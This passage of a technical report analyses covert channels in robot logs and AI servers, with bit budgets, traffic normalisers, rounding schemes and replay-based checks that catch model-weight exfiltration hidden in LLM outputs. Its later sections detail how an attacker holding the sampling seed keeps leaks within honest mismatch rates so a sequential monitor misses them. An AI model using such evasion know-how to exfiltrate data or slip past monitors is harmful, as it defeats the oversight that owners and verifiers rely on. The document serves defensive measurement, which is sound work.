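When errors are dependent, the margin can stay large however many readings there are. Suppose the robot spends one hour in ten on a rough floor that doubles the spread of its wheel errors. A rough hour requires 1.46 megabits, while the average over all hours is 1.13. The budget therefore has to be at least 29% above the average, and taking more readings per hour won't reduce that margin, because the floor affects every reading in the hour.

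The software could then use the rough-floor allowance on a smooth floor and send an extra 0.36 megabits. A trusted vibration sensor would let the gate apply the larger allowance only when the floor was rough. Without such a sensor, the defender could limit how many hours a day use the larger allowance.

The logs an operator most wants may be the hardest to budget for. A robot that hits a shelf, for example, will probably send its least predictable readings in the seconds after the collision, so the gate is most likely to block them then. The gate could hold those readings for a person to examine, but an operator who relied on them to stop the robot remotely would need another channel.

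### An early working count for web requests

Borders and Prakash's count of the unpredicted bits in web traffic gives some idea of how real data behave. The count is close to a code length. They measure each departure from the expected request by its edit distance, the size of the list of changes that turns the expected request into the actual one. They count log2(n) bits for a click on one of n links, plus log2(p) bits if the link is not on the last page loaded, where p is the number of pages in the browsing history.

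Order also counts. A browser should load a page's images and scripts automatically, in a fixed order. If it does so, Borders and Prakash count nothing. If it skips or reorders any of them, they count

log2(m!) + n bits

where n is the number of items on the page and m is the number the browser loaded. The n bits cover which items it loaded, and log2(m!) covers their order. For a page with ten images, of which the browser loads eight in a new order, the count is 25 bits.

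The counting lemma shows that this rule can undercount hidden content. Take a session of 100 pages with one image each. The rule counts skipping one image as 1 bit, but the choice of which image to skip can carry log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. The rule in effect gives loading an image a probability of 1 and skipping it a probability of ½, which add up to 1.5, more than the maximum of 1. Counting an extra bit for every page, including those that load normally, would fix this.

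Borders and Prakash published the count for their six browsing sessions in 2008 and a fuller account, *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, in 2009. Borders's patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (2009), describes a version that also runs the scripts on each page. Many web addresses don't appear in the page itself because scripts build them, and running the scripts reproduces those addresses, much as replay reproduces a robot's computed outputs.

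| Half-hour session | Raw size | 2008 count | 2009 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web mail | 0.62 MB | 37,218 bytes | 3,964 bytes |
| Sports news | 1.19 MB | 49,785 bytes | 13,258 bytes |
| News | 0.50 MB | 16,582 bytes | 3,279 bytes |
| Shopping | 0.91 MB | 26,390 bytes | 6,157 bytes |
| Social networking | 1.40 MB | 15,453 bytes | 12,805 bytes |

The later counts are lower even though they include timing, which the earlier ones left out. The count for web mail fell by almost 90%, while the count for social networking hardly changed, because the site built its web addresses in response to the user's actions, which the system didn't simulate. The sixth session, on a blog with almost no scripts, came to 262 bytes for 136 requests. Timing made up 45% of that and the choice of links another 33%, so even a nearly perfect prediction of the content left about 2 bytes per request.

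The 2009 version counts bits for every request, which fixes the gap in the 2008 rule. It adds up 2 bits to identify which of several lists the predicted address came from, log2(n) bits to identify the address within that list, and the edit distance. The 2 bits are needed because the predictor is chosen after seeing the request.

The system counts 6 bits for timing if the previous request was at most three seconds ago, and more for longer gaps. These counts assume that an outsider can distinguish 16 moments per second. On that assumption, the implied probabilities of all gaps up to five years add up to 0.99, so the timing counts satisfy the lemma's condition. An outsider who can measure timing more precisely could extract more bits than the system counts.

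Borders also proposes predicting more by having a program on the user's computer report mouse clicks and other inputs. The measuring system could replay them to see whether they produce the same request. He argues that nobody needs to trust this program, because false reports would only raise the count. That is true only if the system counts the size of the reports, as he suggests elsewhere in the application, because otherwise a report could contain the hidden message without raising the count.

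A robot's software could help the gate on the same terms. If the software supplied the 64-bit seed of a random-number generator and replay then reproduced 10,000 bits of output, the gate could count 64 bits. It would be better for a trusted source to supply the random numbers, as Borders recommends for web addresses that contain them. The gate would then have the numbers in advance and count zero bits for them.

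Borders tested the system on 507,505 requests from a month of ordinary browsing by ten volunteers. The average request was 980 bytes raw, 132 bytes compressed with gzip, and 15.8 bytes by his count. The standard deviation of his count was 287 bytes, 18 times the average, because requests that matched a predicted address usually counted as a few bytes and many of the others counted as a few hundred.

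This makes a budget much looser than the average suggests. Each volunteer made about 1,700 requests a day, which together came to 27 kilobytes on average. If the requests were independent, a margin of six standard deviations would add another 71 kilobytes, making the budget more than 3.6 times the average. Real browsing comes in bursts and differs between people, so the margin would probably need to be larger.

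In a separate demonstration, Borders inserted a 100-kilobyte leak into a day's traffic. The leak was barely visible in the raw volume but stood out in his count. A daily budget of 98 kilobytes would have stopped it, but would have let through a 70-kilobyte leak on an average day. Borders presented the count mainly as a tool for investigating leaks afterwards. He did not enforce a budget, and wrote that finding suitable thresholds for live traffic would need more research.

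### Checks after release in data centres

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies the same idea to AI data centres. In the paper's scenario, a company has agreed to run only certain kinds of computation, and an outside verifier wants to check that it complies. Neither trusts the other's hardware. If the company ran a forbidden computation, it would have to get the results out, and it could hide them in its ordinary outputs.

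All traffic from the isolated computers would pass through the verifier's device, which records a cryptographic commitment to the encrypted traffic, a short code that fixes the data without revealing it. Occasionally, the verifier picks an output at random, and the company has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden content. Rinberg and colleagues use the same kind of count for language models. If their check would accept any of n tokens, or word fragments, at a given point, the token sent there can carry at most log2(n) bits.

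The company won't want to show its model or its customers' data to the verifier, so Petrie and Mühlhäuser offer three ways to repeat the computation. The company could run it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could run it inside one that the company controls. The third is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no measured limit.

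The main difference from the robot's gate is that these checks come after the data has left, and only on a sample. Cankaya and colleagues, whose data-centre gateway also relies on random challenges, give the formula for how well sampling works. If a fraction p of the records is false, k challenges find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a company that falsifies one record in 1,000, however many records there are.

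Sampling works well against large thefts. If a defender checked the wheel log this way, with 3,200 challenges a month on one-second stretches, software that filled one stretch in 1,000 entirely with hidden data would probably be caught. Such software would send about 3 megabits a month, less than half a percent of the 790 megabits that the honest residual already allows.

Sampling is almost useless for catching a single card number. The software needs only one of the month's 2.6 million stretches to send it, and 3,200 challenges would find that stretch about once in 800 attempts, after the number had been sent. The robot's owner can do better, because the owner can read the log and doesn't have to hide it from a verifier. A gate should be fast enough to check every reading before releasing it, since the wheel log runs at 1,200 bits a second and Borders's system processed web traffic at 1.7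 megabits a second on an ordinary laptop in 2009.

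## Third view: send a coarser or reconstructed log and discard the residual

Even under an hourly bit budget, the wheel-speed log could carry more than 20,000 card numbers an hour. Most of that capacity is in digits that people outside the building may never use. The third view is that the gate should remove those digits before sending the log. It can send its own predictions instead of the readings, round the readings, put fields into a fixed form, or withhold the log and send only alarms and summaries.

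If the gate sends only its prediction, nothing the robot's software wrote leaves the site, provided the software couldn't influence the trusted record. A poor predictor also does less harm here than under a budget, because it makes the outgoing log less accurate without letting the software hide a message in it.

### Active wardens and traffic normalisers

The warden in the prisoners' puzzle only reads the letters. An active warden who rewrote every letter in his own words would destroy any message hidden in the choice of words. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) noted that researchers had discussed the idea for nearly two decades without publishing a working version for networks, and built one for a firewall. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory page on the same model, the warden alters all traffic because a system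 that waits to detect an attack may react after the damage has happened. The first view has the same problem with a thief who wants a single password, since he may have it before the leak is detected.

Fisk and colleagues aim for "minimal requisite fidelity", a level of detail that users still accept but that destroys hidden messages. They find it easier to reach in network protocols than in images. Protocols have strict rules about what each field means, so a warden can work out which changes are harmless and, for certain channels, remove the hidden content completely. In images, which have no such rules, the limit depends on what people can see.

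A gate can standardize or recompute only some of the data in a robot's log. If each report is structured text with 20 named fields, and the receiving program accepts them in any order, the order alone can carry log2(20!), or about 61, bits. That is enough to hide a 53-bit card number. A gate that always writes the fields in alphabetical order removes all 61 bits, and the users lose nothing. The gate can also recompute a distance and send its own result instead of the robot's. Sensor noise is more like the pixel values in an image, because no rule gives the correct last digit.

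Network engineers developed a similar technique against intruders, who can evade a monitoring system by sending packets that the monitor and the target computer interpret differently. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a "traffic normalizer" that rewrites ambiguous packets before the monitor sees them. In the section *A Systematic Approach*, they go through a packet's header field by field, asking what values each field can take, how an attacker could use them and what a change would break. They recommend normalizing everything that can be normalized correctly, because this can stop attacks that nobody has thought of.

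Their method would suit a robot's log, but in the section *Normalization Tradeoffs* they concede that a normaliser can do little about encrypted or covert channels when the computers at both ends are compromised, which the robot's defender has to assume. The robot's gate is in a better position than their normaliser only because it reads the log before encryption and has a trusted record to compare it with.

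A hidden sender and receiver can also adapt to partial rewriting. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021) describes "dynamic" wardens, which switch their rewriting rules at random. These wardens interfere significantly with hidden communication, but the sender and receiver can work out the strategy because the warden has only a limited number of rules. A robot's gate can avoid this problem by building each outgoing report from scratch, with a fixed list of fields and permitted values, so that anything not on the list is not sent.

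Some wardens add random noise instead. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that when the sender and receiver have no secret key, the number of errors needed to disrupt the channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the data, so spreading a message over more data makes it easier to disrupt. This result doesn't apply if they share a key, and software compromised before it reached the robot could easily share one with its receiver. Suppose the gate adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 counts to each wheel reading. Even if the gate keeps the software's average squared error at the honest level, a reading can still carry ½ log2(1 + 4/4), or half a bit. If the gate doesn't restrict the readings, the software can use larger swings to overcome the noise.

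### How many bits a given accuracy requires

Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that let a receiver reconstruct a signal to within a permitted error. For a Gaussian residual with variance σ² and a permitted average squared error D, where the gate and the receiver both have the prediction, the rate is

R(D) = ½ log2(σ²/D) when D is less than σ², and zero otherwise

The formula follows from the entropy of the wheel's error, which was log2(σ) + 2.05 bits. Once the receiver has the coarse version, an error of variance D remains, and specifying it would take another log2(√D) + 2.05 bits. The rate is the difference, ½ log2(σ²/D). It reaches zero at D = σ² because the prediction alone is already that accurate.

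For the wheel, σ² is 4, so the typical error is 2 counts. Reducing it to 1 count takes 1 bit a reading, and each further halving takes another bit. At very low bit rates, the robot's readings add almost nothing. If the gate limited the wheel log to the Orange Book's 1 bit a second, the typical error would fall only from 2 counts to 1.99.

*Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (Gastpar and Sula, 2024) shows that, for a given variance, the Gaussian case needs the most bits. The formula therefore never understates the rate an honest sensor needs, even though real sensor errors aren't exactly Gaussian. In the Gaussian case, the gate can achieve this rate without the prediction. *Wyner-Ziv Coding Based on Multidimensional Nested Lattices* (2011) gives the same relation, D = σ²2^(−2R), when only the receiver has the side information.

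These rates require codes that encode long runs of readings together. A code of rate R for n readings has about 2^(nR) possible outputs, so the software can't pass more than about nR bits through it, even by falsifying every reading. The code is guaranteed to stay within the permitted error only for genuine readings, so false ones may come out badly distorted.

### Rounding the wheel readings

Rounding one reading at a time is simpler. Suppose the gate subtracts the prediction from each reading and rounds the difference to steps of 8 counts, with the middle step centred on zero. The middle step covers everything within 4 counts of the prediction, which is two standard deviations, so 95.4% of honest readings fall there. Another 2.3% fall in the step above and 2.3% in the step below, and readings further out are so rare that the gate can move them to the nearest of the three. The average is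 then

0.954 × 0.07 + 0.046 × 5.46 = 0.31 bits a reading

compared with 3.05 before rounding. That is the average for honest readings. If the gate always accepts all three steps, the software can use them equally often and send log2(3), or 1.58 bits a reading. An hourly bit budget on the rounded log would bring this most of the way back to the honest average.

The gate has to round the difference between the reading and the prediction, not the reading itself. If it rounds each reading to the nearest multiple of 8, the prediction will sometimes lie close to the boundary between two multiples, and the reading is then almost equally likely to round to either one. Averaged over all speeds, the conditional entropy is about 0.65 bits per reading, twice as much as when the gate rounds the difference.

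| What the gate sends | Honest average, bits a second | Most it can carry, bits a second | Typical difference from the robot's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 305 | 1,200 | none |
| Reading rounded to a multiple of 8 | 65 | 900 | 2.3 counts |
| Prediction plus one of three steps | 31 | 158 | 1.7 counts |
| Prediction alone | 0 | 0 | 2.0 counts |

The 1.7-count figure assumes that the gate represents each outer step by 4.7 counts, the average size of honest errors there. Readings rounded to multiples of 8 and used directly are less accurate than the prediction, although they carry far more information. The three steps improve on the prediction by only 0.3 counts, and they are mainly useful for flagging the occasional reading far from the prediction.

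A user who wants to know the wheel's speed might lose nothing by getting the prediction, since the trusted sensor may be better than the robot's own. But the user can't tell from the prediction whether the robot's own sensor is working.

### Faults are in the residual too

Engineers often want the log for what the trusted record didn't predict. If the robot hits a shelf and its wheel stalls, the trusted wheel sensor records the stall, so it will appear in a reconstructed log. But if the robot's own sensor starts to fail, a reconstructed log will show a healthy sensor. Likewise, if only the robot's camera detects a pallet in the aisle, the pallet won't appear in a log rebuilt from wheel sensors and commands.

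Network engineers faced a version of this problem early on. Each internet packet carries a counter that limits how far it can travel, and an intruder can set the counter so that a packet passes the monitor but never reaches its target. A normaliser can prevent this by raising low counters, but that breaks traceroute, a standard tool for diagnosing network faults that uses low counters to find a packet's route. Handley and colleagues leave the choice to each site and warn that people tend to underestimate the long-term drawbacks of such changes.

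In *Anomaly Detection based on Compressed Data*, Marchioni, Enttsel and colleagues (2021) studied whether a detector could still recognise abnormal sensor signals after compression designed for normal ones. Their basic detector scores each signal by its code length under a model of normal data, much as the gate does. Without compression, abnormal signals have longer codes on average. Heavy compression keeps only the components in which normal signals are strongest. The typical abnormal signal is weaker in those components, so its code becomes shorter than normal. At some intermediate level of compression, the average code lengths are equal and the score no longer separates normal from abnormal signals. In simulations with 32-component signals, two practical detectors that relied mainly on normal data failed at around the predicted level.

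Enttsel, Marchioni and colleagues (2025), in *RDD*, identify part of the cause. Ordinary compression uses its bits for the components that vary most and discards those that vary least, which are the most useful for detecting faults. On a robot, such a component might be the difference between two motor temperatures, which hardly changes while both motors are healthy. When the researchers required the compressed signals to stay distinguishable, the best scheme moved some bits to these low-variance components. At a fixed rate, this improved detection but made the signal less accurate.

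Both results concern a detector that receives data after compression. The robot's gate has the full log, so it can check for faults first and send only the result.

### Which uses survive

Routine supervision requires very little of the log. The G1 humanoid sent about 36,000 bits every five minutes. An operator who wanted only the battery level in steps of 5% and one of four alarm levels could receive one of 84 possible reports, or 6.4 bits, in the same interval. The robot's position and completed deliveries could come from the trusted record without adding to those 6.4 bits. Even software that controlled both fields would need nine reports, or about 45 minutes, to send a 53-bit card number.

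Spacecraft operators have used even shorter reports. In JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, an on-board system assesses the spacecraft's health and chooses one of four radio tones to show how urgently the spacecraft needs contact with Earth. This was meant to save time on large antennas, but it also limits a hidden message to 2 bits per tone if the tones go out at fixed times.

Slow wear also remains detectable. Averaging the wheel's errors over a minute reduces the noise from 2 counts to about 0.03, so a drift of a tenth of a count would stand out. An 8-bit average sent every minute covers drifts of about 3 counts either way and can carry at most 0.13 bits a second. But the average hides short events. A one-second jump of 20 counts moves it by only a third of a count, which an engineer couldn't distinguish from a minute of slight drift.

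Other uses need the detail itself. An engineer who wants to know why the robot misread an obstacle needs the camera images from that moment. A company training better vision software needs many such images, and software trained on reconstructed ones would learn the gate's predictions. Someone driving the robot remotely needs live video, which leaves no time for a person to inspect it first.

For most of these uses, the detail doesn't have to leave the site. The full wheel log takes 13 megabytes a day, or less than 5 gigabytes a year, so the owner can store it next to the robot and let engineers work on it there. Camera images take far more space, but the site could keep only the minutes around each fault. If the engineers' conclusion is one of 1,000 standard fault codes, sending it out takes only 10 bits. However, somebody has to travel to the robot, and its manufacturer may have no staff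 nearby.

The owner could also release short extracts on request, up to a monthly limit. Ten seconds of full wheel readings contain 12,000 raw bits, enough for 226 card numbers, so even one extract could leak a small secret. But ten extracts a month would contain at most 120,000 bits, compared with 790 million in the honest residual of a continuous log. The software could fake faults to prompt more requests, so the limit must stay the same no matter how many faults the robot reports.

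## How much deterministic replay leaves unpredicted

An output that replay reproduces exactly, like the distance calculated from the wheel speed, adds nothing to the residual. But running a program twice on the same inputs often gives slightly different results. The gate has to allow those differences or it will block robots that are hiding nothing, and this gives the robot's software some freedom to hide data in its choice among the allowed outputs.

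### What a replay has to fix

Deterministic replay first requires giving the program the same inputs at the same points in its execution. Chen, Moore and colleagues, in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels with Time-Deterministic Replay*, built a system for Java programs that records every incoming network packet and supplies it at the same instruction during replay. For a file server, the recording grew by about 20 kilobytes a minute, and 84% of it was incoming packets. The system doesn't record outgoing packets, because the replay produces them again. A robot with cameras would need a far larger recording, but the recording could stay on site.

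Random numbers are easier. Programs usually compute them from a short starting value, the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers.

Clocks are harder, because a program that reads the time gets a different answer on every run. Chen and colleagues record the answers. Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, instead give the program an artificial time based on how many instructions it has executed. Their system, Deterland, runs whole operating systems this way. It has to stop the program after an exact number of instructions, which ordinary PC processors can't do. They overshot by up to 250 instructions, so Deterland stops 250 instructions early and executes the rest one at a time. This adds 30% to the running time when the program stops every millisecond and about 5% when it stops every 100 milliseconds.

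A program may also have several threads, which run at the same time, and its result can depend on which thread reaches shared data first. Chen and colleagues make the threads take turns, each running for a fixed number of instructions. Deterland gives each virtual machine only one processor, because enforcing a fixed order across several processors is complex and slow.

Even then, the arithmetic may differ. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

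(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, 100.4 rounds down to 100 twice, and both small numbers disappear. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A neural network adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and a graphics processor splits these sums into pieces. The split depends on the type of processor, the software version and how many requests the processor is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that sent a large language model the same request 1,000 times. The model always chose the most probable next word fragment, so there was no deliberate randomness, but it still gave 80 different answers.

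Engineers can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware by using routines that add numbers in the same order no matter how many requests arrive together. Karvonen and colleagues note that a verifier can then require an exact match. Their method is for the more common case where the two computers differ.

### Checking a language model's output

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each position. The servers that both research groups tested then add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. Fixing the random seed fixes the choice, unless the two highest totals are so close that a small rounding difference can change which is higher.

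To check an answer, the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the tokens the server sent and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. Because each check uses the tokens the server sent before that position, one mismatch doesn't spread to the rest of the answer. The model can also process all positions together, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer again.

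Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched, and that the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. They also showed that a test may need the seed to detect a change in the model. They took a model with reduced numerical precision and adjusted the randomness of its sampling until its average code length equalled that of the full model. A test based on that average then did little better than chance, while the test that used the seed still detected the reduced precision.

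The verifier also has to decide which differences count as honest. For one model, switching from one standard serving program to another caused mismatches about as large as those from deliberately lowering precision. Karvonen and colleagues left the second program out of their main honest baseline. Including it would have made the check more tolerant for every server.

### The best-measured limit

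Rinberg and colleagues used this kind of check to limit the theft of a model's weights through its answers. They assume that the attacker controls the server completely, but that the verifying computer is honest and a secure log records every request, answer and seed. They also assume that the attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will replay, or signal through timing.

The attacker also must not influence the seed, because the choice of seed could itself carry information. The paper is inconsistent here, since its main threat model lets outside attackers set the seeds in their requests, while an appendix rules out any influence over seeds. A defender needs the appendix's stricter rule.

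For each token, the replay estimates how likely it is that rounding noise made the server choose it. If the estimate is above a threshold, the token is "safe". Otherwise, it is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices (the top eight in the main results) and "dangerous" if it is not. A safe token can carry at most log2(n) bits, where n is the number of safe tokens at its position. A suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, and a dangerous one about 16, the number needed to pick any token in the vocabulary.

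The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. Only about 2% of positions were undetermined once the seed was fixed. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could exploit at most 0.5% of the output. If the server sent a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one.

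If the full capacity is 16 bits per token, 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 500-token answer. Two such answers would be enough to carry a 53-bit card number.

The 0.5% figure also depends on suspicious tokens staying as rare as they were on an honest server, where they made up less than 0.5% of the total. A server that sent a suspicious token at every position could convey up to 3 bits a token, or 19% of the full capacity. Rinberg and colleagues let the security team decide how many to allow.

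The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of less than 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but its introduction gives 10⁻² percent (0.01%). A 1% rate would mean an average of five false alarms in an honest 500-token answer, while a 0.01% rate would mean one in every 20 such answers. The plots show the rate in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign.

There is a more serious problem in the paper's most general theorem, Theorem 5.1. It considers a check that accepts an answer of ℓ tokens if its code length is at most τ bits a token. By the counting lemma, at most 2^(ℓτ) answers can pass, which limits the hidden content. The theorem also states a limit on the false-alarm rate:

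V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This is below 1 only if τ is more than log2(V), about 16 bits a token. But 2^(ℓτ) is then larger than the number of possible answers, so the check limits nothing. With a useful budget of 1 bit a token, the false-alarm limit for a 500-token answer is 2^7500, which is no limit on a probability.

The limit on hidden content is still correct, but the false-alarm rate must be measured. Markov's inequality gives a rough guarantee. If honest answers average a code length of 0.1 bits a token, at most one in ten can exceed a budget of 1 bit a token.

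Rinberg and colleagues also give tighter limits for a receiver who doesn't know the seed. In their simplified model, 2% of positions offer a choice of two tokens and the rest offer none. If the attacker has little time to search for favourable answers, the limit is slightly above 0.02 bits a token. A further theorem, meant to be stricter, gives 0.86 bits as printed because its formula treats every token outside the sender's control as wrong. A random choice between two tokens is right half the time, and correcting for this lowers the limit to about 0.0003 bits. The 0.02 and 0.0003 figures both assume that the undetermined positions are independent, and the researchers warn that an attacker might find prompts with more such positions.

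### Leaks that look like rounding noise

A patient attacker can try to keep mismatches within the rate that honest traffic produces. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured that rate on four models and tested whether evidence from many answers would expose the attacker. In honest traffic, between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed from the replay, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one such token. A gate that required a perfect match would block all of those answers.

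They first tried the three categories from Rinberg and colleagues with a simple rule of their own, which raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over 250 answers, it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest test runs. This is expected, because 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, and a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would give seven false alarms.

The same rule never detected an attacker who didn't know the seed. The attacker sent only tokens the model ranked highly, which counted as suspicious at worst. The estimated leak was 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.08 bits that correspond to the 0.5% limit, so suspicious tokens need their own limit.

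The new method considers how close the choice was at each mismatch. If the two highest totals in the replay were nearly equal, rounding noise is a likely explanation. If one was well ahead, rounding noise is much less likely. For each answer, the monitor records whether there was a mismatch at or above a certain gap, and then multiplies its running evidence by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if there was such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The honest rate, q, is a cautious estimate from trusted answers. The parameter λ controls how strongly the monitor responds, and the monitor sets it before receiving the answer.

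Suppose 10% of honest answers have such a mismatch and λ is 2. Each mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and each answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If an attacker raised the rate to 30%, the evidence would typically grow from 1 to 200 in about 35 answers.

The evidence starts at 1 and triggers an alarm if it reaches 200. When the output is honest, Ville's inequality limits the chance of this ever happening to at most 1 in 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they underestimated the honest rate, which limits the total probability of a false alarm to 1%. They run seven versions with different gaps and average the evidence. The guarantee applies only while the prompts, model and hardware stay the same as during calibration.

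This monitor detected an attacker who didn't know the seed in every test run, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to detect, because they could tell where honest mismatches were likely. The table gives results for the fastest of three leaks that the researchers tried on each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Honest answers with a difference | Leak by attacker with the seed, bits a token | Test runs that detected it within 250 answers |
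|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The leaks that mostly escaped detection were on the two models with the most mismatches when nothing was leaking. Both models send each token through only some parts of the network. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues hypothesize that a rounding difference can change which parts a token goes through, and so have a larger effect.

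These results are consistent with the first view. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 1.65% mismatch rate leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty per token about whether it will match, and the undetected leak was a quarter of that. Over 250 answers, that leak would still total about 2,100 bits, or 40 card numbers. The researchers conclude that such rates may slow the theft of model weights enough but don't protect small secrets. Each set of 1,000 test runs reused the same 250 answers in different combinations, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on other workloads.

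### When the output appears

Ordinary replay reproduces what a program sends but not when it sends it. For example, a replay may skip the time the original program spent waiting for input. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the timing as well. They cleared the processor's caches before each run, turned off features that change its speed, and used a separate processor core to handle interrupts from other hardware. They also made recording and replaying use memory in the same way, so that both took about the same time.

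The researchers recorded a file server for 100 one-minute periods and replayed the recordings. In 97% of the replays, the running time was within 1% of the original, and the largest difference was 1.85%. Delays between individual packets also stayed within 1.85% of the original, which is 0.14 milliseconds for a typical gap of 7.4 milliseconds. The system detected hidden timing signals in all four tests, including one signal that altered only one packet in every 100. Four statistical detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.81 on that signal, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

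Chen and colleagues argue that delays too small for their system to detect would be lost in network jitter, the random variation in how long packets take to arrive. The median jitter between two US universities was 0.18 milliseconds. But jitter slows this kind of signalling without stopping it. If the jitter is Gaussian with that median size, its standard deviation is about 0.27 milliseconds, and a packet can carry up to

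½ log2(1 + 0.14²/0.27²) = 0.17 bits

At one packet every 7.4 milliseconds, this is 23 bits a second. The true rate would probably be lower, because software that used the full 0.14 milliseconds on every packet would stand out from ordinary timing errors.

Releasing outputs on a fixed schedule puts a firmer limit on what their timing can leak. Deterland collects a program's outputs and releases them only at the end of set intervals. From the timing, an outsider can then learn at most whether a batch was ready, which is 1 bit per interval. That limits the leak to 1,000 bits a second with 1-millisecond intervals, or 10 bits a second with 100-millisecond intervals. If the program always finishes in time, nothing leaks this way.

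This adds a delay of two or three intervals across input and output combined. With 100-millisecond intervals, someone driving a robot remotely would see it respond up to 0.3 seconds late. A robot that sent only one report a minute could leak at most 1 bit a minute through lateness, and the delay would hardly matter.

A schedule doesn't limit what timestamps inside the log can carry. Suppose the robot stamps each wheel reading to the microsecond, and replay predicts the 10-millisecond gaps between readings to within 1.85%, or 185 microseconds either way. About 370 values are then acceptable for each stamp, so it can carry about 8.5 bits, nearly three times the 3.05 unpredicted bits in the reading itself. The gate should write its own timestamps, or number the readings and leave the times out.

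### What carries over to a robot

A robot is in some ways easier to replay than a shared server because it runs one version of its software on one known computer, no other customers change the workload, and the gate can use an identical computer. Rinberg and colleagues give some indication of how much this could help. They collected 1,000 answers to one prompt from OpenAI's hosted 4o-mini, using the same seed each time. At about 5% of the points they compared, answers that had been identical until then diverged. With Llama-3.1-8B on a computer they controlled, the figure was 0.2%, although part of the difference may come from the model.

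Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues handled one request at a time and still found mismatches in up to 1.75% of tokens, so removing the other customers isn't enough to get an exact match. The gate would also have to add numbers in the same order as the robot.

The harder problem is the timing of messages between a robot's programs. In ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, the camera, the wheels and the position estimate may each have a separate program. If a wheel reading arrives just before a camera image, the position program may use both together. If it arrives just after, the program may use an older reading, and the estimate can change by far more than a rounding error.

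The gate can reproduce the estimate if it knows the order in which the messages arrived. But if the robot's software can influence that order, the order counts as part of the residual. With 30 images a second, each arriving either before or after a particular wheel reading, the order could carry up to 30 bits a second. A trusted scheduler that delivered messages in a fixed order would remove those bits but delay some messages.

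Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some output movements as tokens, so the results from language-model servers are a reasonable guide to how often a replay would differ. Others output continuous values, such as joint angles, and rounding differences change the last digits of almost every number instead of occasionally changing a token.

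How much this matters depends on how precisely the robot logs its results. Suppose replay reproduces a distance to within 0.001 millimetres either way. If the log gives whole millimetres, the gate needs to accept two values only when the replayed distance is within 0.001 of the point where rounding changes. About one entry in 500 is that close, and each of those can carry 1 bit, so the average is 0.002 bits per entry. If the log gives ten-thousandths of a millimetre, the gate needs to accept about 21 values for every entry, and each entry can carry 4.4 bits. The extra digits are useless, since even the robot's own computer wouldn't reproduce them.

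Small differences could also build up, because a robot calculates each position from the one before. The gate can prevent this as the language-model checks do, by checking each value the robot logged and then starting the next step from that value. A difference in one step then doesn't carry over into the next comparison.

Before relying on replay, the owner can test it by running the same recording many times and counting the log entries that change. If the log is suitably rounded and the message order is fixed, each computed output might add only thousandths of a bit. Nearly all of the unpredicted information would then come from the sensors.

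## How far sensors and predictive coding can shrink the residual

Replay can't reproduce a raw sensor reading, because the reading is an input to the robot's programs. To shrink this part of the residual, the gate has to predict each reading before accessing it. Predictive coding turns such predictions into a bit count. Video and image formats use it to save space, and the gate can use it to measure how much hidden content a log could carry.

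### Predicting one reading at a time

Suppose the trusted sensor on the robot's wheel shows 1,500 counts, and the robot's own sensor has lately read about 1 count higher. The gate predicts 1,501 and gives every possible reading a probability, using a Gaussian centred on 1,501 with a standard deviation of 2 counts. The log then shows 1,504, which is 3 counts above the prediction. That reading has a probability of about 0.065, so its code length is 3.9 bits, which the gate adds to its running total.

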